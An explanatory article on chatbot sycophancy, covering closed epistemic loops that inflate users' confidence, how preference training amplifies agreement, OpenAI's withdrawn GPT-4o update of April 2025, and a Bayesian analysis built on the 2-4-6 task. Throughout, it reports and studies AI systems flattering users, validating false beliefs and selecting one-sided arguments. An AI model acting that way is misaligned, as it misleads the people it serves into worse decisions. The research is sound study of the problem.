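# AI agreement and overconfidence: closed epistemic loops and their effect on decisions

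## What are overconfidence, a closed epistemic loop and a decision-level harm?

Overconfidence is confidence that goes beyond what a person's evidence supports. Psychologists studied it for decades in people answering quiz questions or estimating quantities. It can now also be studied in people who use chatbots built on large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude. These chatbots tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. Their agreement can make someone surer of an idea without supplying any better reason for it. If the person then treats the agreement as fresh evidence, and nothing from outside corrects the person or the chatbot, the belief and the chatbot's answers reinforce each other in a closed epistemic loop. A mistaken belief may be harmless for years, and the damage it causes when the person acts on it is a decision-level harm.

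In an invented example, a baker has a hunch that small offices in her town would pay for a weekly breakfast delivery, and would put the chances at fifty-fifty. One evening she describes the plan to a chatbot, says she thinks firms will love it, and asks for an opinion. The chatbot calls the idea promising because subscriptions bring steadier income than walk-in trade and no caterer nearby offers one. The next evening she asks how to price the boxes. Her question assumes there will be customers, so the chatbot assumes it too and works out a margin. By the end of the week she has a name, a delivery route and a spreadsheet, and would now put her chances at nine in ten. On Monday she signs a three-year lease on a bigger kitchen without having spoken to anyone who works in an office.

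### Calibration and the kinds of overconfidence

One venture cannot show whether the baker's estimate of nine in ten was too high. Even if the business fails, her estimate may have been right, because things with a 90% chance of success fail one time in ten. Calibration is the match between how sure people are and how often they are right, and it can only be judged over many claims. Suppose the baker writes down ten claims about her trade, holds each of them at 90%, and six turn out to be true. A well-calibrated person would average nine out of ten, so the baker is 30 percentage points too sure. A well-calibrated person could also score that low through bad luck, but if the claims are unrelated, they would get six or fewer right in only about one in eighty such sets of ten. Calibration is also different from knowledge, since a person who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly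 calibrated but cannot predict how any toss will land.

Moore and Healy, in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), pointed out that researchers had been using "overconfidence" for three different errors. Overestimation is thinking one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five out of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is ranking oneself too high among others, as when she guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too certain that one's belief is accurate. Researchers usually test for it by asking a question with a numerical answer, such as the length of the Nile, and having people give a range that they are 90% sure contains the answer. The ranges are far too narrow and contain the right answer less than half the time.

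These errors do not rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they tend to underestimate their score but believe they did better than others. Moore and Healy argue that this happens because people know their own performance imperfectly and other people's even less well, so both guesses stay close to what they expected beforehand, especially the guess about others. Someone who does badly on an unexpectedly hard quiz therefore guesses too high a score for herself and an even higher one for the rest of the class. Overprecision is more persistent. In the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, changing how the question was asked could reduce it but did not produce underprecision.

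The baker could be overconfident in any of the three ways. She might expect 40 client firms and get 15, wrongly think she would run the service better than the caterer across the river, or be 90% sure that the number of clients will fall between 35 and 45. A chatbot that praises her talent may increase a different kind of overconfidence than one that endorses her forecast, so an experiment that measures only her forecast could miss the effect of the praise.

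The baker's score on the ten claims has a weakness that Moore and Healy describe as the first problem with the field. Being too sure that a particular answer is right is both overestimation and overprecision, and nobody can separate the two from such data. About three quarters of the overestimation studies they counted had measured confidence this way. Asking about the whole set of answers helps separate them. If the baker guesses that nine of her ten claims were right, she has overestimated by three. If she also insists that the total could not be below eight, she is overprecise as well.

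### How much an answer is worth as evidence

Calling someone surer than the evidence allows presupposes some way of saying how much it does allow. The standard one is Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability by how much more likely the new evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. That "how much more likely" is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the baker rings ten offices, four of them place an order, and a response this good is three times as probable if the business would work as if it would not. She began at even odds, so the sum is

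1:1 × 3 = 3:1, or a probability of 75%.

Suppose the chatbot would call the plan promising 95 times in 100 if the plan were good, and 90 times in 100 if it were bad. By the same calculation, the ratio is 95 to 90, about 1.06, which moves the baker from 50% to a little over 51%. Praise that would have come either way is close to worthless as evidence, however warm it is. Batista and Griffiths (2026) give an example in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, where a chatbot will probably give an affirming reply whether it is asked if films are getting longer or if they are getting shorter. If the baker gives such a reply the weight that four real orders would deserve, her arithmetic may be correct, but she is using the wrong ratio, and she moves from 50% to 75%, then to 90% after a second reply.

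The reasons that come with the praise can be more informative than the praise itself. No caterer nearby sells breakfast subscriptions, for example, and she can check this fact, which is relevant to her plan. But a program that produces supporting reasons for whatever plan it receives will also find two or three true ones for a bad plan. So the fact that all the reasons support her plan is almost no evidence that it is good, though each reason still deserves some weight.

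### When the loop closes, and what opens it

A closed epistemic loop requires three conditions: the AI's answer depends on what the person already believes, the person treats the answer as independent evidence for that belief, and no outside signal corrects it. Batista and Griffiths call the resulting update circular because the person revises a belief using examples that the system generated as if the belief were true.

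If the baker's chatbot gave the same verdict whether she sounded keen or doubtful, it could still be wrong, but its mistakes would not depend on her hopes, and some would contradict them. Withholding her opinion would not be enough to achieve this, because questions also carry beliefs. *Confirmation Bias in Generative AI Chatbots* (Du, 2025) discusses a user who asks why a theory is definitely true and gets a reply that starts from that premise. Similarly, the baker's question about prices stated no opinion but presupposed that she would have customers.

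Suppose instead that the answers are still slanted, but she knows it. She discounts the praise as she would an estate agent's brochure. She picks out an idea or two but doesn't change her odds, so the chatbot's agreement has not affected her confidence.

Or she rings twenty offices and finds two that are interested. A signal like this is useful because her belief can't influence it and because it can contradict her. A friend who has read only the chatbot's summary of the plan doesn't really provide one. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026), a paper on chatbots and delusion, uses the phrase "epistemic friction" for the resistance that other people normally supply, and identifies its absence as the worry common to several accounts of how chatbots reinforce beliefs. The paper also argues that describing the problem in terms of beliefs and feedback can overlook a more basic change, in which long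 affirmation alters a person's sense of reality itself. That objection applies most strongly to delusional spirals, conversations in which confidence in a false belief keeps rising from turn to turn. It applies less to the baker, whose sense of reality is intact and who has only misjudged her odds.

A closed loop can also be temporary. The baker will learn most of what she needed to know from the first month's orders, but her loop stayed closed until Monday, which was long enough to affect her decision.

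A closely parallel loop can form in the training of AI models, without a person in it. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, consider systems that learn from the output of their own predecessors. They call such a loop epistemically closed to the extent that the training targets, the evaluators and the evidence all come from the same family of models, with no independent signal of correctness. A rising score may then mean only that the system's outputs and its evaluations agree more closely. An experiment, a measuring instrument or a proof checker could provide the missing signal, so it need not come from a person.

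In their simplest model, a little outside correction can remove most of a discrepancy. If outside data get a weight of 10% in every round, nine tenths of the remaining discrepancy survives each round, and only about an eighth of the original is left after twenty rounds. At a weight of zero, all of it remains. These figures don't apply directly to a baker, who does not average her beliefs with outside data at a fixed rate. Still, they make it plausible that a person can talk to an agreeable program a great deal without harm, provided that she keeps getting some outside information and gives it weight.

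### Bubbles, echo chambers and confirmation bias

Writers on the subject often use the term echo chamber. Du, for example, describes the chatbot as a potential digital echo chamber. *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, defines the term more narrowly and distinguishes it from an epistemic bubble. People in a bubble don't hear relevant voices, for example because they get their news from friends who think alike. Members of an echo chamber may hear outside voices but have learned to distrust them, because belonging requires agreement with certain core beliefs, including reasons for thinking outsiders dishonest or unreliable. Showing people the evidence they have missed can burst a bubble, but in an echo chamber it may strengthen the belief.

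The baker's situation is closer to a bubble. It isn't an echo chamber, because she trusts her accountant and just hasn't phoned him. It also has the fault that Nguyen calls bootstrapped corroboration, which is counting agreement as support when it was bound to occur. He borrows from Wittgenstein the example of a reader who goes through a stack of identical newspapers and grows surer of the headline with every copy. He also imagines someone who chooses which peers to trust because they favour the Paleo diet, and is then encouraged that they all agree.

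The dieter only selected friends, who may each have reached their view independently, but a chatbot composes its reply from the user's own words. Batista and Griffiths make the same distinction between language models and search engines, which filter existing material. The loop is also smaller than anything Nguyen describes, since it needs only one person and one program. It could become an echo chamber in his sense if the chatbot's replies began to include reasons to dismiss the accountant's doubts.

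Confirmation bias lies in the person alone. Du defines it as the tendency to seek, interpret and recall information that fits what one already believes, then extends the term to chatbots that go along with a prompt's premise. Using the term only for people makes it easier to see that the loop does not require confirmation bias. On Batista and Griffiths's account, a perfectly rational reasoner with no stake in being right would still be misled if she assumed that the system drew its examples from the world at large when it had drawn them to suit her hypothesis.

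A biased user presumably makes things worse by asking leading questions and stopping at the first pleasing answer. *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026), a review article, bases its argument on such users. It proposes the term "artificial confidence" for certainty sustained by the structure of the interaction rather than by the evidence, and contrasts this with classical overconfidence, an error within one person. The contrast helps explain where the excess confidence comes from, but the way to measure it is still to compare how sure people are with how often they are right.

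### From a distorted judgement to a worse decision

Suppose the lease will cost the baker €60,000 if the service fails and earn her €30,000 if it works. Signing then pays, on average, only if the chance of success is above two thirds. At 51% she should stay in her old kitchen, and at 75% or 90% she will sign. The chatbot's praise hurt her because it raised her estimate above two thirds. If it had raised her estimate from 20% to 50%, or from 70% to 90%, she would have been just as miscalibrated, but her decision would have been the same. Evidence that a chatbot raises certainty is therefore not enough to show that it worsens decisions. The outcome doesn't show whether a decision was good either, since a baker may profit by luck from a lease she had no good reason to sign.

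Decision-level harm occurs when a person acts on a judgement that an AI system has distorted. It differs from harm contained in the system's output, such as a slur or a recipe for poison. For example, OSnews' *Will AI chatbots be the tobacco of the future?* quotes a Guardian report on an Amsterdam IT consultant who, within months of downloading ChatGPT, had put €100,000 into a start-up based on a delusion. The term has no settled usage, and several groups of researchers have named similar concepts.

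The closest term to "decision-level harm" is probably "interaction harms", which Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) use in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They mean harms that develop through repeated exchanges and lie in the effect on the user, whatever the content. The term includes emotional dependence, which need not involve a decision, but excludes harm from acting on a single bad answer.

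*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) separates three ways in which a conversation can lead someone wrong. Its example is a person deciding whether to back a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince the person that the forest is scrubland, pressure them into a ranking of nature and economic need that is not their own, or draft a public comment that fails to say what they think. In the third case, the person's judgement is sound and only their action goes wrong, so it is a borderline case of decision-level harm as defined here.

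Their analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, found a severe potential for distorted beliefs in fewer than one in a thousand. The analysis could usually identify only the potential, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next. But some transcripts showed users taking real-world steps based on conspiracy theories that the AI had validated, or sending messages it had drafted and then regretting them.

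De Miguel Velazquez observes in *Beyond Templates* that safety evaluations tend to examine the model by itself, although most real-world harm comes from interactions between people and AI. Such tests overlook conversations in which, as Ibrahim and colleagues explain, each reply looks benign but the overall pattern does not.

How safe an answer is to act on also depends on who is asking. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) had an AI judge score how safe it would be to act on answers to questions about health and money. The answers scored about 5 out of 7 when the judge had no information about the user, but the same answers scored about 3 when the judge had the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The exact numbers depend on the judge and its instructions, and the study did not check them against human experts on a large scale. Scores were lower with the profile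 for all three models tested, in both subjects.

The baker's transcript would pass a fact-check. Subscriptions do bring steadier income, no nearby caterer offers one, and the margin on the boxes is correct. But the replies never address how many offices would pay, and no single reply could show that the chatbot would have been just as agreeable to a sceptical baker. Finding that out requires giving the chatbot the same plan twice, once with enthusiasm and once with doubt, and comparing the replies. Showing that the chatbot made her decision worse also requires comparing that decision with what she would have done after a franker answer or no answer.

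## Why do chatbots agree with their users, and do users want it?

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants for comments on poems, arguments and maths solutions, then asked again while adding that they really liked or really disliked the piece. The comments became warmer or cooler to match the stated opinion. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, repeated the test on OpenAI's newer GPT-5.4-mini. Excluding ties, its feedback was more positive than its feedback with no stated opinion in 95% of cases when the user claimed to like the work, and in 2% when the user claimed to dislike it.

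The usual explanation is that people prefer to hear agreement and that companies train chatbots on what people prefer. Both claims have some support, but the evidence for each is weaker than their more confident proponents imply.

### Four kinds of agreement

The baker's chatbot could agree with her about a fact by confirming her mistaken belief that no café in town delivers. It could validate her as a person by telling her she is right to ignore her doubting husband. It could flatter her by calling the plan brilliant. Or it could select its arguments, giving three reasons for the plan and leaving out the obvious one against it, though everything it said might be true.

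A chatbot can validate a user while contradicting what the user said. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that they did what was right for them.

Naveed and Fain showed the same thing with numbers. They made four versions of GPT-5.4-mini by changing its standing instructions. The "objective" version was told to put accuracy above agreement while staying respectful, the "soft" version to be supportive and criticise only gently, and the "hard" version to agree even at the expense of the facts. The default version had no such instructions. On questions about users' personal situations and opinions, the soft and hard versions both validated the user in 94% of replies, so validation rates alone would not have distinguished them. But when a simulated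 user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the soft version ended up with the right answer 45% of the time and the hard version only 9%.

Agreement is often correct, so Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, count a reply as a failure only when it agrees with a claim that needed correction or qualification. They call this "inappropriate agreement".

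### How preference training can reward agreement

A language model first learns to continue text, and its developers then tune it on examples of good answers. Preference training usually comes next. People read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to score any answer, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for making it too different from the model before this step.

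Suppose raters see pairs of answers that are equally good except that one endorses the user's plan and the other doubts it, and they pick the endorsement 60% of the time. In the standard model of such choices, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds, here ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when a chatbot trains on scores like these. Ideally, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(β × score) and rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes. If the untrained chatbot endorsed a bad plan half the time, and the answers differ only in that one respect, then

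odds of endorsing the plan after training = 1:1 × 1.5^β.

At β = 1 the chatbot endorses the plan 60% of the time, as often as the raters preferred it. At β = 5 the odds are 7.6 to 1, so it endorses the plan 88% of the time, much more often than the raters preferred it.

The invented figures illustrate a general result. Shapira and colleagues prove that, with light training, agreement with false beliefs rises if the agreeing answers score higher on average than the correcting ones. With heavier training, the average is no longer enough to predict the change, because a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can outweigh the rest. The effect also depends on how often the chatbot agreed before training. A chatbot that had endorsed the bad plan once in a hundred times would, at β = 5, do so about seven times in a hundred. Training therefore shifts a model less if it already states the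 fact correctly almost every time.

### Do raters prefer agreement?

The mechanism requires raters to favor agreement, and Sharma and colleagues checked for this preference in 15,000 pairs of answers from a public set of ratings collected by Anthropic. They used GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive, and tested which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Its effect was modest, since no single feature changed the chance that raters would prefer an answer by more than about six percentage points. Raters also tended to prefer more truthful answers.

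Raters can reward agreement without liking it if they fail to spot the error. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts around 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two answers, a persuasive one that agreed with the misconception and one that explained the truth. The workers tended to choose the truthful answer, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They didn't hold the beliefs themselves, so the agreeing answers weren't flattering them. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot from 2023, had a similar weakness and scored the agreeing answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

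Bhattacharjee and colleagues at Meta used three sets of ratings, including Anthropic's, to recheck the explanation that people teach chatbots to flatter them. In Anthropic's set, people preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, whose annotators came from five countries. The gap was often widest where agreement was right, as with accurate factual claims. The researchers conclude that the data weaken the simple form of the explanation.

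That conclusion is fair, but training could still amplify a small preference for agreement. Excluding ties, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the Anthropic comparisons, almost the same as in the example above, where hard training turned 60% into 88%. If agreement mostly wins because the user is right, a reward model might learn to favour correct answers, or it might simply learn to favour agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a chatbot on the ratings, so their analysis doesn't show which would happen. The source of the ratings also matters. When users made moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the more agreeable answer led by 23 points in Chatbot Arena but trailed slightly in Community Alignment.

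Training before the preference stage must also contribute to sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when preference training began, though some forms of sycophancy increased during it. When they used the reward model from that training to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two forms decreased.

The criteria used to rate a chatbot's answers can also encourage agreement. Developers now often have an AI judge rate answers, and the judge needs written criteria. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write criteria for "supportiveness", the result penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". They trained a small model under criteria that stressed each of 20 such values, and again under criteria that stressed its opposite. Inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% when the criteria stressed the values and 36.9% when they stressed the opposites.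 The researchers had picked values likely to show an effect. Among values picked at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

The other source of agreement arises after training, from the notes many chatbots keep on their users. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models tested, by seven points on average, while a stranger's profile made little difference. The profiles were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is unknown. But a chatbot that has notes on the baker's hopes from an earlier conversation may be more agreeable, even if she words her new question neutrally.

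### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known public case involved GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. One of several changes in the update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

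Before release, the update did well in OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, and it released the update because the users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

The update combined several changes, so this episode can't establish how much the buttons contributed. But it shows that a company can mistake a rise in approval during a test for improvement.

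### How much chatbots agree

Cheng and colleagues compared 11 models with people and reported that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often. The figure is easy to misread because it appears to be an average of three gaps in percentage points. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time and the models about 87%, which is 48 points more and over twice as often. On posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. The human figure was zero by design, because the researchers chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong. On descriptions of harmful or dishonest acts, the models endorsed the act 47% of the time.

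The spread between models was fairly narrow. In a chart reproduced by The Decoder, the 11 models ranged from 38 to 55 percentage points above the human rate on advice questions. These rates, including the 87% figure, count only replies that took an explicit side. The typical model gave such a reply to only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions.

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) measured how chatbots select arguments. They wrote 60 opening messages, each describing a decision, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, and which way the user was leaning. They sent these to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1, and counted the arguments on each side. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. This imbalance was slightly smaller in the earliest models, but showed no significant trend from 2024 to September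 2026.

The slant was milder than one might expect from Cheng and colleagues' results. In the chatbot that Conlon and Schwardmann used in their own experiment, about 64% of the arguments in the first replies favoured the user, compared with 50% for an even-handed chatbot. Roughly three quarters of the 102 models were less one-sided than this chatbot. About a quarter of the replies contained no arguments, and the researchers scored these as balanced, which moves every model's score closer to 50%.

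Models appear to differ much more when only misplaced agreement is counted. Without any user profile, the rate of misplaced agreement in the 14 models that Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%. Averaged over the models, the rate was 14% for messages from users who welcomed disagreement and 34% for messages from users who signalled that they didn't want it and who were also the least likely to look for correction elsewhere.

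### Do users want it?

In an international survey that Naveed and Fain cite, people named truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Their ratings of actual conversations are harder to interpret.

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their conduct. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher for quality. They also trusted the endorsing chatbot's competence and integrity more, and were about 13% more inclined to use it again. Cheng and colleagues considered including a neutral chatbot for comparison, but left it out after finding that people often took neutral replies as approval. Naveed and Fain cite Rathje and colleagues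 as finding a similar preference in political conversations.

Conlon and Schwardmann got the opposite result. About 1,500 people discussed decisions with either a default chatbot or one instructed to help them feel confident in the option they were leaning towards, without knowing which they had. After each conversation they rated the chatbot and said whether they wanted the same one again, and the researchers carried out one of these choices for 1% of participants. On five-point scales, the more sycophantic chatbot scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 lower for enjoyment. Demand for it was 1.5 percentage points lower, though chance could more easily explain that difference. These effects are tiny. Moving from GPT-4o to the newer GPT-5.2 raised usefulness by 0.18 points, so the choice of model mattered more to participants than the extra agreement.

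Naveed and Fain compared a default chatbot with a franker "objective" version and two more agreeable ones, "soft" and "hard". In one experiment, 200 people each discussed three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version. The objective version got the lowest ratings. On a five-point scale, it averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the hard version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the default. People also trusted it less than the default. The soft and hard versions did not score significantly higher than the default on any rating. Yet the objective version was the most reliable when a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer, finishing with the right one 82% of the time, against 60% for the default. Naveed and Fain call this mismatch the accuracy-approval gap.

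In the other experiment, 198 people wrote two emails and revised them with the chatbot's feedback. Those who used the objective version added about 15 words on average, compared with 9 for the default, but their final emails were not measurably better. At least on an easy task, franker feedback lowered users' approval without any visible benefit.

| Study | Less agreeable version | More agreeable version | Ratings of the more agreeable version |
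|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Criticises the user's conduct | Endorses it | Higher for quality, trust and wish to return |
| Naveed and Fain | Puts accuracy first | Default | Higher for respect, satisfaction and trust |
| Naveed and Fain | Default | Soft or hard agreement | No clear difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Default | Builds confidence in the user's leaning | Slightly lower for usefulness and enjoyment |

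These results could all fit a single curve, with approval rising as a chatbot goes from critical to about as supportive as current products, then leveling off or dipping. The endorsing chatbot in Cheng and colleagues' live experiment agreed about as often as commercial ones, so their comparison falls on the rising part of the curve. Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison falls past the rising part, and they suggest that existing models may already be near the level users like best. Naveed and Fain had about 50 people per version, too few to detect a drop as small as the one Conlon and Schwardmann found.

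Whether users want agreement may also depend on the subject. Someone who wants to hear that they were right in a quarrel may prefer plain help with a savings problem. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied posts from the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted direct answers, while people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought affirmation. People who post about sycophancy aren't typical users, but the contrast suggests that an average rating may hide opposite preferences.

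People may also dislike a frank chatbot's tone and would accept the same disagreement in kinder words. Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone and agreement together, so their results don't show which one mattered. Cheng and colleagues varied tone separately, giving some replies a warm, human style and others a neutral one, and the preference for endorsement did not depend on a warm style. But warmth is not quite the same as tact, and none of these studies compared a tactful correction with a blunt one. Naveed and Fain also measured accuracy and approval in separate tasks, so their results don't show that participants would choose a wrong answer over a right one.

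### The slower loop

If people rate agreeable answers higher and developers train on those ratings, the next model will agree more and may get higher ratings again. This loop runs over months and many users, whereas the baker's ran over a week. It is closed in the same sense as hers if the developer also judges the new model only by users' approval.

Cheng and colleagues think that training on immediate satisfaction has probably already made models more appeasing, and that companies have little reason to reverse this while agreement keeps users coming back. Conlon and Schwardmann see no market pressure towards more sycophancy, because they found a flat trend and no demand for more of it. Both could be right if training on user satisfaction makes chatbots as agreeable as people like, but no more. The trend may also be flat partly because developers have deliberately limited sycophancy. After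 the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. Counting arguments in 102 models can't distinguish the effect of user preferences from that of developer restraint.

Users also give approval ratings too early to record most of the harm. In its first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The baker would have given a thumbs-up on the first evening, when the chatbot called her plan promising. If the service fails a year later, she will have no way to record that, and her earlier rating will still count in the chatbot's favour.

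## How can an agreeing chatbot mislead someone who reasons correctly?

The baker gave praise more weight than it deserved. A more careful person might ignore the praise and consider only the examples that come with it, but she could still be misled if she assumed the examples were a fair sample when the chatbot had chosen them to suit her idea. Batista and Griffiths derived this result from Bayesian updating and tested it with a number puzzle from 1960, which is also the easiest way to understand the mathematics.

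### The 2-4-6 task

Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a simple rule and asked them to discover it. The students wrote down other sets of three numbers, with their reasons for choosing them, and the experimenter said whether each set fitted. They announced a rule when they felt highly confident of it. The correct rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Six students got it right on their first announcement, while 22 first announced a wrong rule, most often that the numbers go up in twos.

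One first-year student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5. All four fitted, so she announced that each number was two more than the last. The actual rule was only that the numbers go up, so every triple that followed her rule would fit. Trying a triple that broke her rule, such as 2-4-7, would have shown her the mistake, because it fitted too. The students who were right first time had tried eight triples on average, and for every triple that agreed with a reason they had written down, nearly two clashed with one. Those who were wrong had tried fewer than four, with about one clash for every four agreements.

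Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this habit positive testing, which means checking the cases where one expects a "yes". They argue that it is often sensible. A "yes" can occur whether the guess is right or wrong, but a single "no" to a case that should have fitted proves the guess wrong. The best test is therefore the one most likely to give an unexpected answer. If a doctor thinks she knows who is at risk of a rare disease, she will find healthy people in her supposed risk group much sooner than she will find a patient outside it. Positive tests are useless only when every case that fits the guess also fits the truth, as with "up in twos" and "increasing".

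Batista and Griffiths changed the rule to "all three numbers must be even", a case that Klayman and Ha had also worked through. The triple 8-10-12 fits both this rule and "up in twos", so a "yes" doesn't show which is right. Testing 1-3-5, which goes up in twos but is odd, or 4-6-2, which is even but doesn't go up in twos, would distinguish them. Under this rule, positive testing would have shown someone who believed "up in twos" that she was wrong, if she tried an odd triple. Wason printed the records of three students who first announced a wrong rule. All three had tried an odd triple, and under the new rule they would have heard "no".

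They could have heard it because they chose which triples to ask about but didn't control the answers. If a chatbot chooses the triples instead, and offers only those that fit both the user's guess and the real rule, 1-3-5 and 4-6-2 will never come up.

### Why 8-10-12 makes a careful reasoner surer

A triple that fits two rules can be strong evidence for one of them. Among the numbers from 1 to 20, eight triples fit the narrow rule "even numbers that go up in twos", while 1,000 fit the broad rule "any three even numbers" if numbers may repeat. If someone picks a triple at random from those that fit the true rule, 8-10-12 is 125 times as likely under the narrow rule as under the broad one. A user who believes the example was random is therefore right to become much more confident in the narrow rule. Her conclusion is unreliable only because the chatbot chose the triple to match her guess.

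Suppose that under the narrow rule every example is a stepped triple like 8-10-12, and that under the broad rule one in five is stepped and the others are irregular, like 2-14-6. After one stepped triple, a user who started at even odds favours the narrow rule by 5 to 1, a probability of 83%. A second raises the odds to 25 to 1, or 96%, and a third to 125 to 1, or 99%.

### The derivation

In Batista and Griffiths' general version, a user has seen some first data d₀, here 2-4-6, and has a degree of belief p(h | d₀) in each possible hypothesis h. She states one of them, h*, and receives a new example, d₁. An unbiased source ignores h* and draws d₁ from the true process. A sycophantic source draws it from p(d | h*), the examples one would expect if h* were true. She takes either kind of example as independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

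p(h | d₀, d₁) = p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / S(d₁)

Here S(d₁) is the probability she gave to seeing d₁ before it arrived. It adds up the contributions of all the hypotheses she considers possible:

S(d₁) = Σ p(d₁ | h′) × p(h′ | d₀), summed over every hypothesis h′.

Now imagine many users with the same starting beliefs who talk to the sycophantic source. Batista and Griffiths assume that users state hypotheses in proportion to belief, so if each gives a hypothesis a 30% chance, 30% of them will state it. To find the average belief in h after one example, take the belief that each possible d₁ would produce and weight it by how often users receive that d₁:

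average belief in h = Σ over d₁ of [p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) / S(d₁)] × [Σ over h* of p(d₁ | h*) × p(h* | d₀)]

The last bracket contains the same sum as S(d₁), with h* written in place of h′. The two cancel, which leaves

average belief in h = Σ over d₁ of p(d₁ | h) × p(h | d₀) = p(h | d₀).

The final step holds because the probabilities of all possible examples under any one hypothesis add up to one. The average belief after the exchange therefore equals the belief before it. This derivation doesn't depend on the true process, so the average would be the same whatever the truth was, and in that sense the users have learned nothing.

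After n examples, a single user's belief in h is proportional to her starting belief multiplied by the likelihood of each example. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and over a long run that sum is close to n times the average of log p(d | h) across the examples the source produces. Her belief therefore concentrates on the hypothesis with the highest average. That hypothesis is the true one if the source is unbiased and the truth is among the hypotheses she considers, but it is h* if the source keeps drawing from p(d | h*).

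### Why the average can stand still while everyone grows surer

Suppose 100 users start out thinking the narrow and broad rules are equally likely, and the broad rule is true. Fifty state the narrow rule, receive a stepped triple and become 83% confident in it. The other fifty state the broad rule. Forty of them receive an irregular triple, which rules out the narrow rule, and ten receive a stepped one, so they also become 83% confident in the narrow rule. In total, 60 users give the narrow rule 83% and 40 give it zero, so their average confidence in it is still 50%.

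Yet both groups have become surer of the rule they stated. Users who stated the narrow rule are now 83% confident in it, and those who stated the broad rule are 83% confident in theirs on average. The two shifts are equal and opposite, so they cancel out. An unbiased source would have drawn examples from the broad rule for all 100 users. Eighty would have known the answer after one example, and on average all but one would have known it after three.

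Half of the users who talked to the sycophantic source are right, but only by chance. A survey comparing average opinion before and after the conversations would show no change, even though half the group has become more confident of something false.

The single-user result assumes that the user sticks to h*, whereas the average result lets users state a new hypothesis each round. If users choose which hypothesis to state in proportion to their current beliefs, the average still does not move, and each user still eventually becomes certain of one rule or the other, though not necessarily the one they named first. In the example, one in six of those who began with the narrow rule would eventually settle on the broad one, and an equal number would switch the other way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) reports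 a similar split in simulated conversations, where a chatbot that always flattered left half the users nearly certain of a falsehood.

### What the result depends on

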